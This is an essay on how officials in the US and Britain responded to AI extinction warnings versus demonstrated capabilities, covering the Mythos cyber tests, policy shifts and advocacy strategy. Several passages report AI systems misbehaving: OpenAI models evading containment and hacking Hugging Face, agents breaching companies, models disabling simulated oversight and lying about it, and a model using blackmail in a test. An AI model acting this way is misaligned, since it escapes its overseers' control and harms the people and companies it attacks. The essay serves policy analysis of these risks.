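On 11 February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to discuss AI's opportunities rather than its safety, the theme of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he said that restricting AI would unfairly benefit established companies and that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry". He also dismissed the near-term fear that AI will replace workers, saying that it would never replace human beings and that industry leaders who worried about this "really miss the point".

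Vance went on to say that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. He advised governments to ask who would benefit when a "massive incumbent" requested safety rules. All Global News' *JD Vance on AI* reports that he became more conciliatory towards the end and acknowledged that safety concerns were important.

Three days later Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025), listed its priorities as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It would no longer study bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", which is hard to reconcile with dropping bias from its remit. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said it had focused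 on security from the start.

The most alarming vocabulary did disappear from the announcement, which did not mention extinction or loss of control. But the institute kept its work on the most severe risks, which people who fear extinction had wanted, and lost the work on bias that many of their critics cared about. Officials who had decided that extinction warnings were discredited and that present harms were the serious subject would probably have done roughly the reverse. Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group that wants AI to benefit society, was disappointed and said in UKAuthority's report that the government appeared to be pivoting from safety to national security.

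In June the American institute also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that censorship and regulation had gone on for too long "under the guise of national security", according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Lutnick was attacking the national-security argument, which an adviser might have chosen as a safer alternative to warning of extinction.

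In a November post, Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which he described as a $1 billion plot by effective-altruist billionaires, including Moskovitz (reported in Fortune, 2025). Raji and Venkatasubramanian had worried in 2023 that the same donors would distract Congress from regulating the harms of existing AI, whereas Sacks wanted less regulation of AI altogether. An expert who took Open Philanthropy's money could therefore expect criticism from both sides of the debate over regulation.

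### New governments, China, growth and lobbying

The change of president explains much of the American turn, since an administration that arrives intending to undo its predecessor's rules doesn't need to lose faith in any expert first. Trump cancelled Biden's order on safety tests on his first day in office, and three days later signed his own order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. Vance's speech came weeks later, and Sacks's posts months later.

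A change of government explains less in Britain, because the Labour government elected in July 2024 had promised binding rules for the most powerful models. By February 2025 it had also published a plan to make Britain richer through AI. Kyle opens his statement on the UK Parliament website with that plan, then says none of it is possible unless the country can mitigate the risks. He saw security work as a way to make people confident enough to use AI. This explains the institute's new name more naturally than a loss of trust in its scientists does.

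Competition with China appears in nearly every American argument against restrictions. Budd told Raw Story that the United States shouldn't slow down "because China's not slowing down", though he wanted companies to have their engineers work on safety. In posts in September 2026, Trump claimed that China was the only country pleased by the "sick conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and told his followers, "Don't kill the Golden Goose!" (Edelson, 2026, *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions*). Someone who thinks this way can accept that AI is dangerous and become even keener to build it first, as Lord Markham did in the House of Lords.

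The evidence for industry lobbying is the most specific. In May 2026 Trump was close to signing an order that would have set up government testing of advanced models. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, played key roles in lobbying him not to sign. White House officials told TechCentral.ie that Sacks had phoned the president and stopped the order at the last minute because the industry thought it too burdensome. The narrower order that Trump signed in June gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of assessing models' cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). This happened more than a year after the 2025 turn, so it cannot have caused it, but it shows how a few executives can change a policy without anyone's credibility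 being at issue.

Extinction warnings may still have made it easier for officials to turn away from AI safety, by giving opponents of regulation a convenient target. "Doomer" works as an insult because some people do predict doom, and Sacks would have found it harder to mock a forecast about hospital computers. But those opponents already had other reasons to oppose regulation.

### Officials who changed their minds in 2026

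Vance's change of mind is the most striking. In April 2026 he held a call with the heads of the largest AI companies, including Amodei and Sam Altman. *How Anthropic’s Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, Wall Street Journal, 2026) reports that he was alarmed by new models, such as Anthropic's Mythos, that could find weaknesses in software on their own. A White House briefing on what the models could do had contributed to his alarm. He feared attacks on small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, not extinction.

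Sacks complained on his podcast that people were treating Mythos "like some existential threat", and said it wasn't one as long as everyone used AI tools to strengthen their defences.

| Official | Earlier | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| JD Vance, US vice president | Told the Paris summit that he was not there to discuss safety (2025) | Alarmed by possible AI attacks on banks, hospitals and water plants |
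| David Sacks, adviser to Trump | Declared doomer narratives wrong (2025) | Did not think Mythos an existential threat |
| Donald Trump, US president | Cancelled Biden's order on safety tests (2025) | Signed a narrow order on cyber capabilities, then called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" |
| Ted Lieu, Democratic congressman | Signed the 2023 statement | "Still freaked out", and surprised by the speed of progress |
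| Kanishka Narayan, British AI minister | Wrote that superintelligence "must be taken seriously" (2025) | Suggested that he was worried about extinction |

Rep. Ted Lieu made his remark in July, according to his office's *Lieu criticizes GOP colleagues for lack of strategy on AI* (2026). He had become more worried but still wanted to balance guardrails against innovation and the race with China.

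When Trump called the danger a hoax in September, more than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the broadcaster MS NOW that they took AI risks seriously. "It's not a hoax," said Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who added that anyone telling the president it was should look at what Anthropic and other leading companies had seen. Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called Trump's view "the least popular position in America". Taking AI risks seriously does not require believing that AI could kill everyone, and these lawmakers were a small minority of the more than 250 Republicans in Congress.

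The September alarm was not due only to Coxon and his former colleagues. In *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, LaCasse (2026) links lawmakers' interest to recent cyber incidents and the fear that developers were losing control of their models. In July OpenAI's models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Officials in Europe were also growing concerned, as the EU's call for limits that month and Andy Burnham's warning in November show.

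### Did the "doomer" label end access?

Talk of extinction did not cost the best-known people credibility with officials. Altman met Trump on the sidelines of a Republican convention in Dallas the week before the "hoax" posts, an anonymous source told the Associated Press. Amodei met Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, in April, although he had signed the 2023 statement and Sacks had spent months attacking doomers. Kyle announced an agreement with Anthropic on the same day he removed "safety" from the British institute's name, and the press release quoted Amodei.

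Amodei's serious trouble with the US government came mainly from a contract dispute. According to Platformer, the Pentagon tried to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use its models for every lawful purpose. Some officials were phasing out the models while others were trying to extend their use.

How officials treat the heads of AI companies is a poor guide to how they treat everyone else, because governments need what those companies sell. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, is a better test. He is among the most outspoken people warning about extinction and has no AI model to sell. After a bipartisan Senate briefing in September 2026, he said lawmakers were taking the risks more seriously, as Cirrone (2026) reports in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*. But campaigners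 have an incentive to report progress, and Tegmark is famous. News stories would not cover an unknown researcher who frightened an aide and never heard from the office again.

Some legislators raise the subject themselves. At a congressional roundtable in April 2026, according to Rep. Min's office, experts were asked whether the AI race might mean "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us." An expert who disagreed with him could have said so without being the first to bring up extinction.

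Avoiding talk of extinction did not reliably prevent pushback. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, said that future AI systems might go through a process "just like an FDA drug", meaning the checks that the Food and Drug Administration makes on medicines. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) reports that Wiles and Sacks quickly played this down. Hassett worked for the president and had used an ordinary comparison, so his colleagues were presumably objecting to the regulation.

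Amodei's essay of 12 September, which called for slower development, is a similar case. It gave a near-term warning that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Two days later Trump lumped such concerns together as "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity" and called them a hoax. Amodei's employees had talked of extinction earlier that week, which may have affected how Trump understood his warning. If so, their framing damaged his message, though Trump had opposed restrictions long before Amodei or his employees spoke.

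Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had an easier time in June when he asked the administration to prepare for AI that improves itself without human help, which is central to many arguments about extinction. Bloomberg Government's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026) reports that he praised Trump's new order and presented self-improving AI as one more national security risk to add to the order. His wording may have helped, but so did belonging to the president's party and asking only for an addition to voluntary tests.

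### A speaker, a field and an issue

An expert can lose an official's trust without hurting anyone else's credibility. A whole profession can also lose influence even as officials give more priority to the problem it studies, if they turn to other advisers.

| What might suffer | Signs of harm | Signs against |
|---|---|---|
| One speaker | A senior Democrat said that extreme predictions undermine those who make them | Altman and Amodei kept meeting senior officials |
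| The field | The American institute lost "safety" from its name; Sacks alleged a doomer conspiracy | By May 2026 the renamed institute was preparing to review new models |
| The issue | Trump called the danger a hoax | Dozens of members of Congress asked for action, and some Republicans contradicted him |

The evidence is strongest for harm to individual speakers, though one anonymous lawmaker's account can't show how common that harm is. The field did suffer setbacks in 2025, but the American institute recovered part of its role within a year. Britain's institute, now called the AI Security Institute, has moved to the Cabinet Office, close to the prime minister.

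To show that the framing itself did the damage, researchers would need to compare experts who were alike except in how they talked. Public records would allow a rough version. The names of the people who signed the 2023 statement are public, and so are the witness lists for congressional hearings. Researchers could match each signatory with a similar expert who did not sign, count their invitations before and after May 2023, and calculate:

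effect of signing = change in signatories' invitations − change in the others' invitations

Suppose the signatories and the others both averaged two invitations a year before the warning, and that afterwards the signatories averaged three and the others three and a half. The effect is (3 − 2) − (3.5 − 2), or minus half an invitation a year. The signatories would have noticed only that they were getting more invitations, because interest in AI had grown so much, and not that the warning had reduced the increase. Conversely, even if the warning had no effect, an expert could have lost invitations in 2025 because a new administration wanted to hear less about AI risk from anybody.

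None of the episodes in Washington, Paris or London offers a comparison like this. Even a careful count would have weaknesses, since people who sign such statements may already be more outspoken, and some committees invite witnesses to argue with them. Researchers should also count Republican and Democratic invitations separately, in case an expert lost one party's trust while gaining the other's.

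The senior Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong still wanted Congress to get "a better handle" on AI. This lawmaker supported a special committee, partly because it would be "a waste" for the lawmaker's own staff to learn so much about AI when the committee could do it. If Congress creates that committee, its members and staff will choose which experts to hear, and they may not share this lawmaker's view of extreme predictions.

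## Do demonstrated capabilities and incidents persuade governments better?

In 2026 governments responded quickly to evidence about AI that they could examine themselves. British ministers wrote to the country's business leaders about Mythos Preview, a model that could attack computer networks on its own, eight days after Anthropic announced it. President Trump signed an order on testing such models less than two months after the announcement, although he had cancelled his predecessor's order. In July OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into another company's systems, and members of Congress proposed a bill within days. However, most of the measures that took effect concerned computer security, and an official can worry about hackers without considering loss of control. Such evidence also goes out of date quickly.

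### How careful authors write about severe risks

A measured account of AI risk can include extinction. Yoshua Bengio, who signed the 2023 statement, also chairs the scientific assessment that governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit. Its latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues, 2026), describes loss of control as a risk of uncertain likelihood and potentially extreme severity. It reports that some experts consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

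In their chapter on loss of control, Bengio and colleagues describe what would have to be true for it to happen, but give no p(doom). AI systems would need the ability to undermine human control and a tendency to use that ability. People would also have to deploy them somewhere they could do serious harm, such as a power grid or a cloud computing service.

An official can follow the evidence on each of these conditions separately. For example, models disabled simulated oversight in laboratory experiments and then made false statements about what they had done, but AI agents still lost track of long tasks. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems could not yet cause a loss of control. They also listed open questions, including whether today's abilities would develop into dangerous ones.

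The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" for ministers. Acting early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may mean acting after the harm has happened. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, some of them nominated by governments, and it makes no policy recommendations, so governments can easily accept it but can also easily ignore it.

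*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. Even the lower figure should worry a minister, because an attacker can try again. At 7% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%.

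The staff were just as specific about what they had not shown. Their simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so they could not "say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended systems. They claimed only that it could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access. The model failed a second simulation involving industrial equipment, but they warned that this proved little because it had got stuck on the ordinary computers.

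### Officials who adopted this language

Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, cited the first edition of the Safety Report at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, the month he removed "safety" from the British institute's name. He said that Bengio's team had warned of risks from the models themselves, not only from people who misuse them, and that nobody yet knew the full extent of those risks. He added, in stronger terms, that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". He also reassured companies that testing was not a barrier to selling their products.

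Campaigners soon began using the speech. García Martínez recommends quoting it to parliamentarians as proof that a minister has acknowledged the danger. She often jokes that a robot doing a backflip makes the point better than any polished pitch, and she finds that real examples of worrying AI behaviour help persuade people whose own experience of AI has been unimpressive, "even if only partially".

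Other British officials have been similarly careful. In October 2025 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, listed autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control" among potential future risks. He said he was choosing his words carefully because of the risk of scaremongering, and was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios", according to the House of Lords Library. In March 2026 Kanishka Narayan, who had written a foreword to the Safety Report the month before, told Parliament that many experts took the possibility of losing control seriously, according to Parallel Parliament.

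Careful wording doesn't guarantee that governments will listen, though. A few days before Kyle spoke in Munich, governments met in Paris for the summit at which JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, says discussion of the new Safety Report was "relegated to a back room". Delegates heard from the opening address onwards that existential risk was science fiction, but there was little talk of current harms either. President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI at the summit. The hosts wanted to talk about growth, and a more cautious description of the risks would probably not have changed that.

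### What Britain did about Mythos

The British government passed the institute's test result on to companies. In *AI cyber threats*, an open letter of 15 April, technology secretary Liz Kendall and security minister Dan Jarvis told business leaders that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any other model the institute had assessed (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They did not mention that the simulated networks in the test had no defenders.

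The ministers also wrote that the capabilities of leading models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* gives the AI Security Institute's February estimate as 4.7 months, for cyber capabilities alone. Over a year, a doubling time of 4.7 months means roughly a sixfold increase, while four months means an eightfold one. The ministers may have had a newer estimate. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both went well beyond the February trend, though the institute could not tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump. The institute calls such measures "inexact predictors", because AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, and easily completes others that people find hard.

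After this alarming introduction, the ministers made modest requests. They asked boards to discuss cyber security, obtain a basic government certificate and sign up for official warnings. They explained that the defences against AI-driven attacks were the same as those against ordinary ones. A company could do everything in the letter without having an opinion about the future of AI.

The test also gave Britain something to offer abroad. In Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), Kendall said many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from the institute, and that Britain would work with France, Germany and Canada. She had an interest in promoting her own institute, but other governments can apply a testing method themselves, which they can't do with a warning.

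This influence depends on AI companies' cooperation. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic left the institute out of pre-release testing of a model for the first time. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before. Even so, ministers who rely on test results may have none for the model that worries them most.

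### What the United States did

Trump's order of 2 June offered help to much the same places that Vance had worried about in April. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) names "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities". It also invites developers to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, based on their cyber capabilities. The scheme is voluntary, and the order does not authorise any compulsory licence.

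The administration soon went further than its own order. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Mythos 5, it suspended foreigners' access to that model and Fable 5. *AISN #77*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), attributes the suspension to concern about the models' cyber capabilities. Officials later lifted the restrictions on Fable 5. They also asked OpenAI to limit the preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while they assessed it, and OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July.

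No extinction warning had led this administration to hold back a product. Its officials had spent the previous year complaining about regulation and doomers, so their response to Mythos is good evidence that a demonstrated capability can persuade people who dislike the broader argument about AI risk. They may also have cared more because foreign governments and criminals could use these models against the United States, a concern that has little to do with how anyone described the risk.

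The grounds for these decisions were mostly secret. In an August letter published by the Office of Sen. Schiff (2026), senators wrote that a "black-box" government process could drive customers to Chinese models. They noted that one Chinese laboratory's share price had roughly doubled after the June suspension. Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) called the responses to new models "haphazard". The administration had just announced that its framework for reviewing models was finished, but according to Fortune (2026) it did not disclose the contents. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reportedly seen a draft and suggested changes.

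Published test results had won some trust in Congress. In a June letter, the Office of Sen. Budd (2026) defended the American testing centre's practice of publishing its findings and called its experts a "trusted resource" for the leading companies. Ted Budd questioned the companies' motives in September, but he seems to have trusted government testers more. This gives advisers a good reason to bring the testers' results to a meeting.

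Even a demonstrated capability can look like marketing. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the argument that Anthropic had exaggerated the model's abilities. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. That is a fair reason not to treat Mythos as unique, but it is hardly reassuring, because at least two companies had such a model.

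### The Hugging Face incident

The events of July came much closer to what people who fear loss of control had been predicting. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that several OpenAI models were taking internal tests of their hacking ability, with fewer safeguards than usual. They got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI called this a "warning shot" and wrote that AI agents could now take dangerous actions "that no human directed".

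Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before anyone had publicly connected it to OpenAI. On 21 July, OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible and called the intrusion an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Hugging Face later counted 17,600 hacking actions by two OpenAI models in five days, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Reveals if He's Looking at AI Controls*. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents had also hacked into companies from supposedly secure internal environments.

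OpenAI was able to stop its models, so this was not a loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it. But their description of agents as losing track of long tasks looked dated five months after they published it. In their Transformer article *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, they had already explained that they were adding shorter updates because one report a year could not keep up.

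People drew different lessons from the incident. OpenAI promised stricter isolation for its models and more monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, thought the incident proved that no company could make AI safe "working in secret", and called for every defender to have broad access to AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, cited the incident, Mythos and a 2025 laboratory test in which an Anthropic model used blackmail, and concluded that existing safeguards might not be enough.

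Members of Congress mostly wanted to know what had happened. The Office of Rep. Casar published a letter that criticised OpenAI for not releasing its logs and called for hearings, a full investigation and federal guardrails. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) requested a briefing and were troubled that OpenAI had apparently not noticed the attack while it was happening. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, it would have the Commerce Department accredit outside auditors and create a post to oversee AI security.

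These requests show one practical advantage of an incident over a forecast of extinction, which is that a committee can ask a company for its records and question the people responsible. But several of the legislators needed little persuading. Lieu had signed the 2023 statement, and Greg Casar went on to co-sponsor the September bill to ban superintelligence. The incident probably did more to give worried legislators a reason to act than to persuade unworried ones.

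It did not persuade the president. Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, received a briefing and was monitoring the situation. When reporters asked Trump about controls the following week, he answered, "I don't want to restrict," because whoever wins at AI is "going to win". He gave much the same answer in September to people who talked about extinction. An official who opposes restrictions because of their drawbacks will not necessarily change his mind when shown better evidence of the danger.

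| Evidence | Government | What it did | Did it bind companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of Mythos Preview | Britain | Wrote to business leaders; offered to share testing methods abroad | No |
| New cyber capabilities, including those of Mythos | United States | Ordered better cyber defences and a review of new models | No, the review is voluntary |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | United States | Suspended foreigners' access in June | Yes, for a time |
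| Hugging Face incident | White House | Monitored the situation | No |
| Hugging Face incident | Members of Congress | Demanded briefings and hearings; proposed a kill switch bill | Only if the bill becomes law |
| 80 incidents, including Hugging Face | California | Sued OpenAI in November | A court must decide |

*California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* (Linford, 2026) describes the lawsuit in the last row. Linford calls the 80 cases "loss-of-control incidents", using the phrase much more loosely than Bengio and colleagues do.

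By the end of November, companies themselves were asking for limits. *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* (Linford, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model until January and asked Congress to consider a wait of 60 to 90 days before much more capable models help to improve future ones. OpenAI and Andy Burnham followed with calls of their own. The incident may have contributed to these calls, but so may September's public argument about extinction.

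### What changed conservatives' minds in focus groups

The research firm Engagious compared company heads' warnings with the Hugging Face incident, almost by accident, in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). It held two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In these dial tests, participants turned a dial to show how they felt about a message while they listened to it.

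In the first round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Engagious then removed the three names and told the story of Hugging Face in simple language. In the second round, people no longer saw the future dangers as implausible "fearmongering", and the story horrified many of them.

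OpenAI had disclosed the incident a week before the first round began, yet most people in the second round had never heard of it. An incident can therefore persuade people only if someone explains it to them, and that person chooses which parts to tell.

The comparison between the rounds is weak. They used different people and different scripts, and Engagious did not randomly assign people to a script. It calls the effect "sizable" but gives no figures and doesn't say how many people took part. Among other changes, the second script admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the more popular claim that AI is dehumanising. Either change could have made the audience more receptive. Engagious was also looking for a case for regulation, and it dismissed the arguments in the opposing script as mostly weak.

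Still, the conservatives' reaction resembles what Republican senators have said about the companies' motives. The warnings that failed came from people who sell AI or own companies that do. Engagious did not test a warning from an independent scientist such as Geoffrey Hinton, whose name seems to help persuade British parliamentarians.

Engagious also asked about six policies:

- The Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks.
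- AI companies would have to report worrying incidents.
- Companies would need a "kill switch" to turn off AI in a crisis.
- The United States would tighten export controls on AI chips.
- States could pass AI safety laws if Congress did nothing.
- Citizens would have more say over data centres.

People supported all six measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe, and they did so in the first round, before the script mentioned Hugging Face. Conservatives disliked "more regulation" in general but were more willing to accept particular measures. An adviser who wants compulsory incident reports may therefore be able to win support for them without settling the argument about catastrophe.

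### When a near-term warning meets a test

Near-term claims can be publicly shown to be wrong, and warnings about biology are the best example so far. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. AI was also beating experts on written biology tests. Someone could easily have told a minister that anyone with a chatbot could now make a dangerous virus.

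Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this claim in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks like those involved in building a virus. About half could use only the internet. The rest could also use leading AI models with the safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

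An adviser who had said that AI would turn novices into virologists would have to explain the trial's result. The companies would not, because they had said only that they could not rule out the possibility, and the trial did not rule it out either. So few people finished the core tasks that a trial of this size would probably have missed any effect smaller than a tripling of the success rate. People with AI also got further through most of the intermediate steps. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

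The trial tested models from mid-2025, and companies had already replaced many of them when the results appeared in February 2026. An official who cites the trial as proof that today's AI can't help a novice is also making an overconfident near-term claim, though a reassuring one.

Reassuring results can go out of date even faster. In April the British institute reported that Mythos Preview had failed its industrial simulation. A newer version of the same model then completed both simulations. A minister who remembered only the first result would have been wrong within weeks, even though her advisers had briefed her correctly. Advisers who use test results have to date them and return when they change, which also gives them a reason to ask for another meeting.

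### Attention to a narrower problem

Near-term warnings can also lead officials to act only on the near-term risk. If a campaigner fears extinction but tells officials about hacking, they may address only hacking. Trump's June order does not mention biological weapons or AI escaping human control. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises the order as treating AI as a strategic asset and an "emerging attack vector". Senator Jim Banks had to ask the administration separately to prepare for AI that improves itself. The British letter to businesses was narrower still, and a firm could have done most of what ministers wanted by updating its software and backing up its files.

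These measures are useful, and some may also reduce larger risks. A government that learns to test models for hacking can later test them for other abilities, and better-defended networks would be harder for an escaped AI system to enter. But a minister could reasonably decide that she has dealt with AI risk once hospitals' computers are secure, and do nothing further.

The Hugging Face incident was harder to treat as an ordinary security problem because no criminal or foreign government had directed the attack. The kill switch bill and California's lawsuit both address what AI systems do without instructions. The type of incident may therefore matter more than whether the evidence is concrete. Officials learn about hacking from a demonstration of hacking, but they may not worry about AI acting against its developers' wishes until they see it happen.

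International agreements have also become more specific about evidence than about what to do with it. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". These commitments are more practical than anything in the Bletchley Declaration, but the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Each government will still have to decide for itself whether to act on a test result that is bad enough to share.

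## Should someone who fears extinction begin with nearer risks?

An adviser who fears extinction can reasonably begin with nearer risks, provided she says in the same conversation what worries her most. The strongest objections to starting there are objections to hiding the larger fear, and most of them don't apply if she raises it within a few minutes. There is less support for a slower strategy, in which campaigners recruit people over jobs or data centres and hope they will come to fear extinction later. Nobody seems to have measured how often that happens, and a PauseAI organiser who once believed in the strategy has changed their mind.

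### The case for directness

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares (2025), who gave the Harvard talk described earlier, argues that people who fear extinction should say so "loudly and often", even if they work in policy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit he leads, republished the essay.

He thinks officials take their cue from the speaker's manner. A minister will probably treat extinction as an embarrassing belief if an adviser mentions it as though she were confessing to something, and is more likely to take it seriously if she presents it as a serious danger that Nobel laureates and company heads also see.

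Soares also thinks substitute arguments provide poor support for the policies the speaker wants. Suppose an adviser believes that superintelligence will probably kill everyone, but talks to a minister only about terrorists who use chatbots. The minister may sensibly offer to tighten controls on laboratory supplies, which would do nothing about superintelligence. If the adviser then steers him back towards limits on AI development, he will wonder what was wrong with his solution.

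In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, an online supplement to the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares argues that people are good at noticing when a speaker makes arguments she considers secondary. Such arguments tend to sound slightly off, for the same reasons that she gives them less weight. An official who notices will conclude that she is confused or hiding something, and will stop relying on her. Soares also doubts that there is time to spend years leading officials from familiar problems up to superintelligence. He expects them to lose patience with an adviser who talks only about biological weapons this year and returns next year to say that everyone is going to die.

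Soares uses "courage" to mean naming the danger, and he is happy for people to do it politely. In his example of doing this well, a speaker tells a senator "you don't have to agree with me", states her view, offers to explain it and suggests working together in the meantime where their interests overlap. One reader noticed that most of Soares's good examples begin with "I", as in "I don't think humanity should be doing it", which leaves the listener free to disagree. The bad examples tend to begin with phrases like "we can all agree".

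### What Soares reports from his meetings

Much of the evidence for this advice is Soares's account of private conversations. At a dinner in late 2024, he encouraged the other guests to tell an elected official what they really feared. Their boldest suggestion was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied, "My worries are much bigger than that," and described superintelligence wiping out humanity in a process that could start within three years.

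The story shows that cautious guests can underestimate their listener, which they could have avoided by asking what worried the official. It doesn't show that bluntness persuades people, because the official was evidently afraid before anyone at the table had spoken bluntly. In the online supplement, Soares tells a very similar story in which the guests brought up AI-assisted terrorists. It may have been a different dinner, or the details may have changed in the retelling.

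Some people have told him that politicians at such dinners say what they think their supporters want to hear. He can't fully answer them, because he is not free to share the details.

The endorsements of his book are easier to check. Soares recalls approaching about seven national security professionals, of whom five praised it strongly and one had no time. The other, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, was sceptical that AI was leading towards human extinction but thought it prudent to guard against the worst outcomes. The national security figures Soares quotes had left their government posts, so they could praise a frightening book without having to act on it. Most elected officials declined to comment, and when Soares wrote the essay, none of the members of Congress who had praised the book in private would endorse it publicly. An adviser who speaks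 directly may therefore get a sympathetic hearing well before anyone supports her in public.

### Is the danger obvious to the listener?

In the most useful replies under Soares's essay, a reader called Buck agreed that speakers should not sound ashamed, but objected to Soares's suggestion that they present the danger as obvious. A listener who doesn't find it obvious will wonder whether the speaker thinks he is an idiot, or whether she is an ideologue who doesn't know how many people disagree with her. He may also feel unable to say, "Actually, that's not obvious. Why do you think it?"

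Buck recommends adjusting the argument to what the listener already believes. An official may agree with a claim, reject it, have heard it and be unsure, or never have considered it. Someone who has never considered it may accept it at once or have no opinion. Buck suggests that "AI is a huge deal" is easier to accept than the idea that an AI might want to take what belongs to us.

Soares replied that he didn't want anyone to pretend. He was thinking of people who argue among themselves about whether the risk is 25% or 90%, then sound hopelessly uncertain when an official asks how bad things are. He would rather they start with what both sides of that argument believe, which is that companies are trying to build superintelligence with very little idea of what they are doing, and that this is reckless.

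Another reader thought this would misrepresent some people in the 25% group. Someone who puts the risk at 25% may believe that a badly designed halt would make things worse, so she can't honestly say "this should stop" without explaining what kind of halt she wants, even if the explanation makes her speech less engaging.

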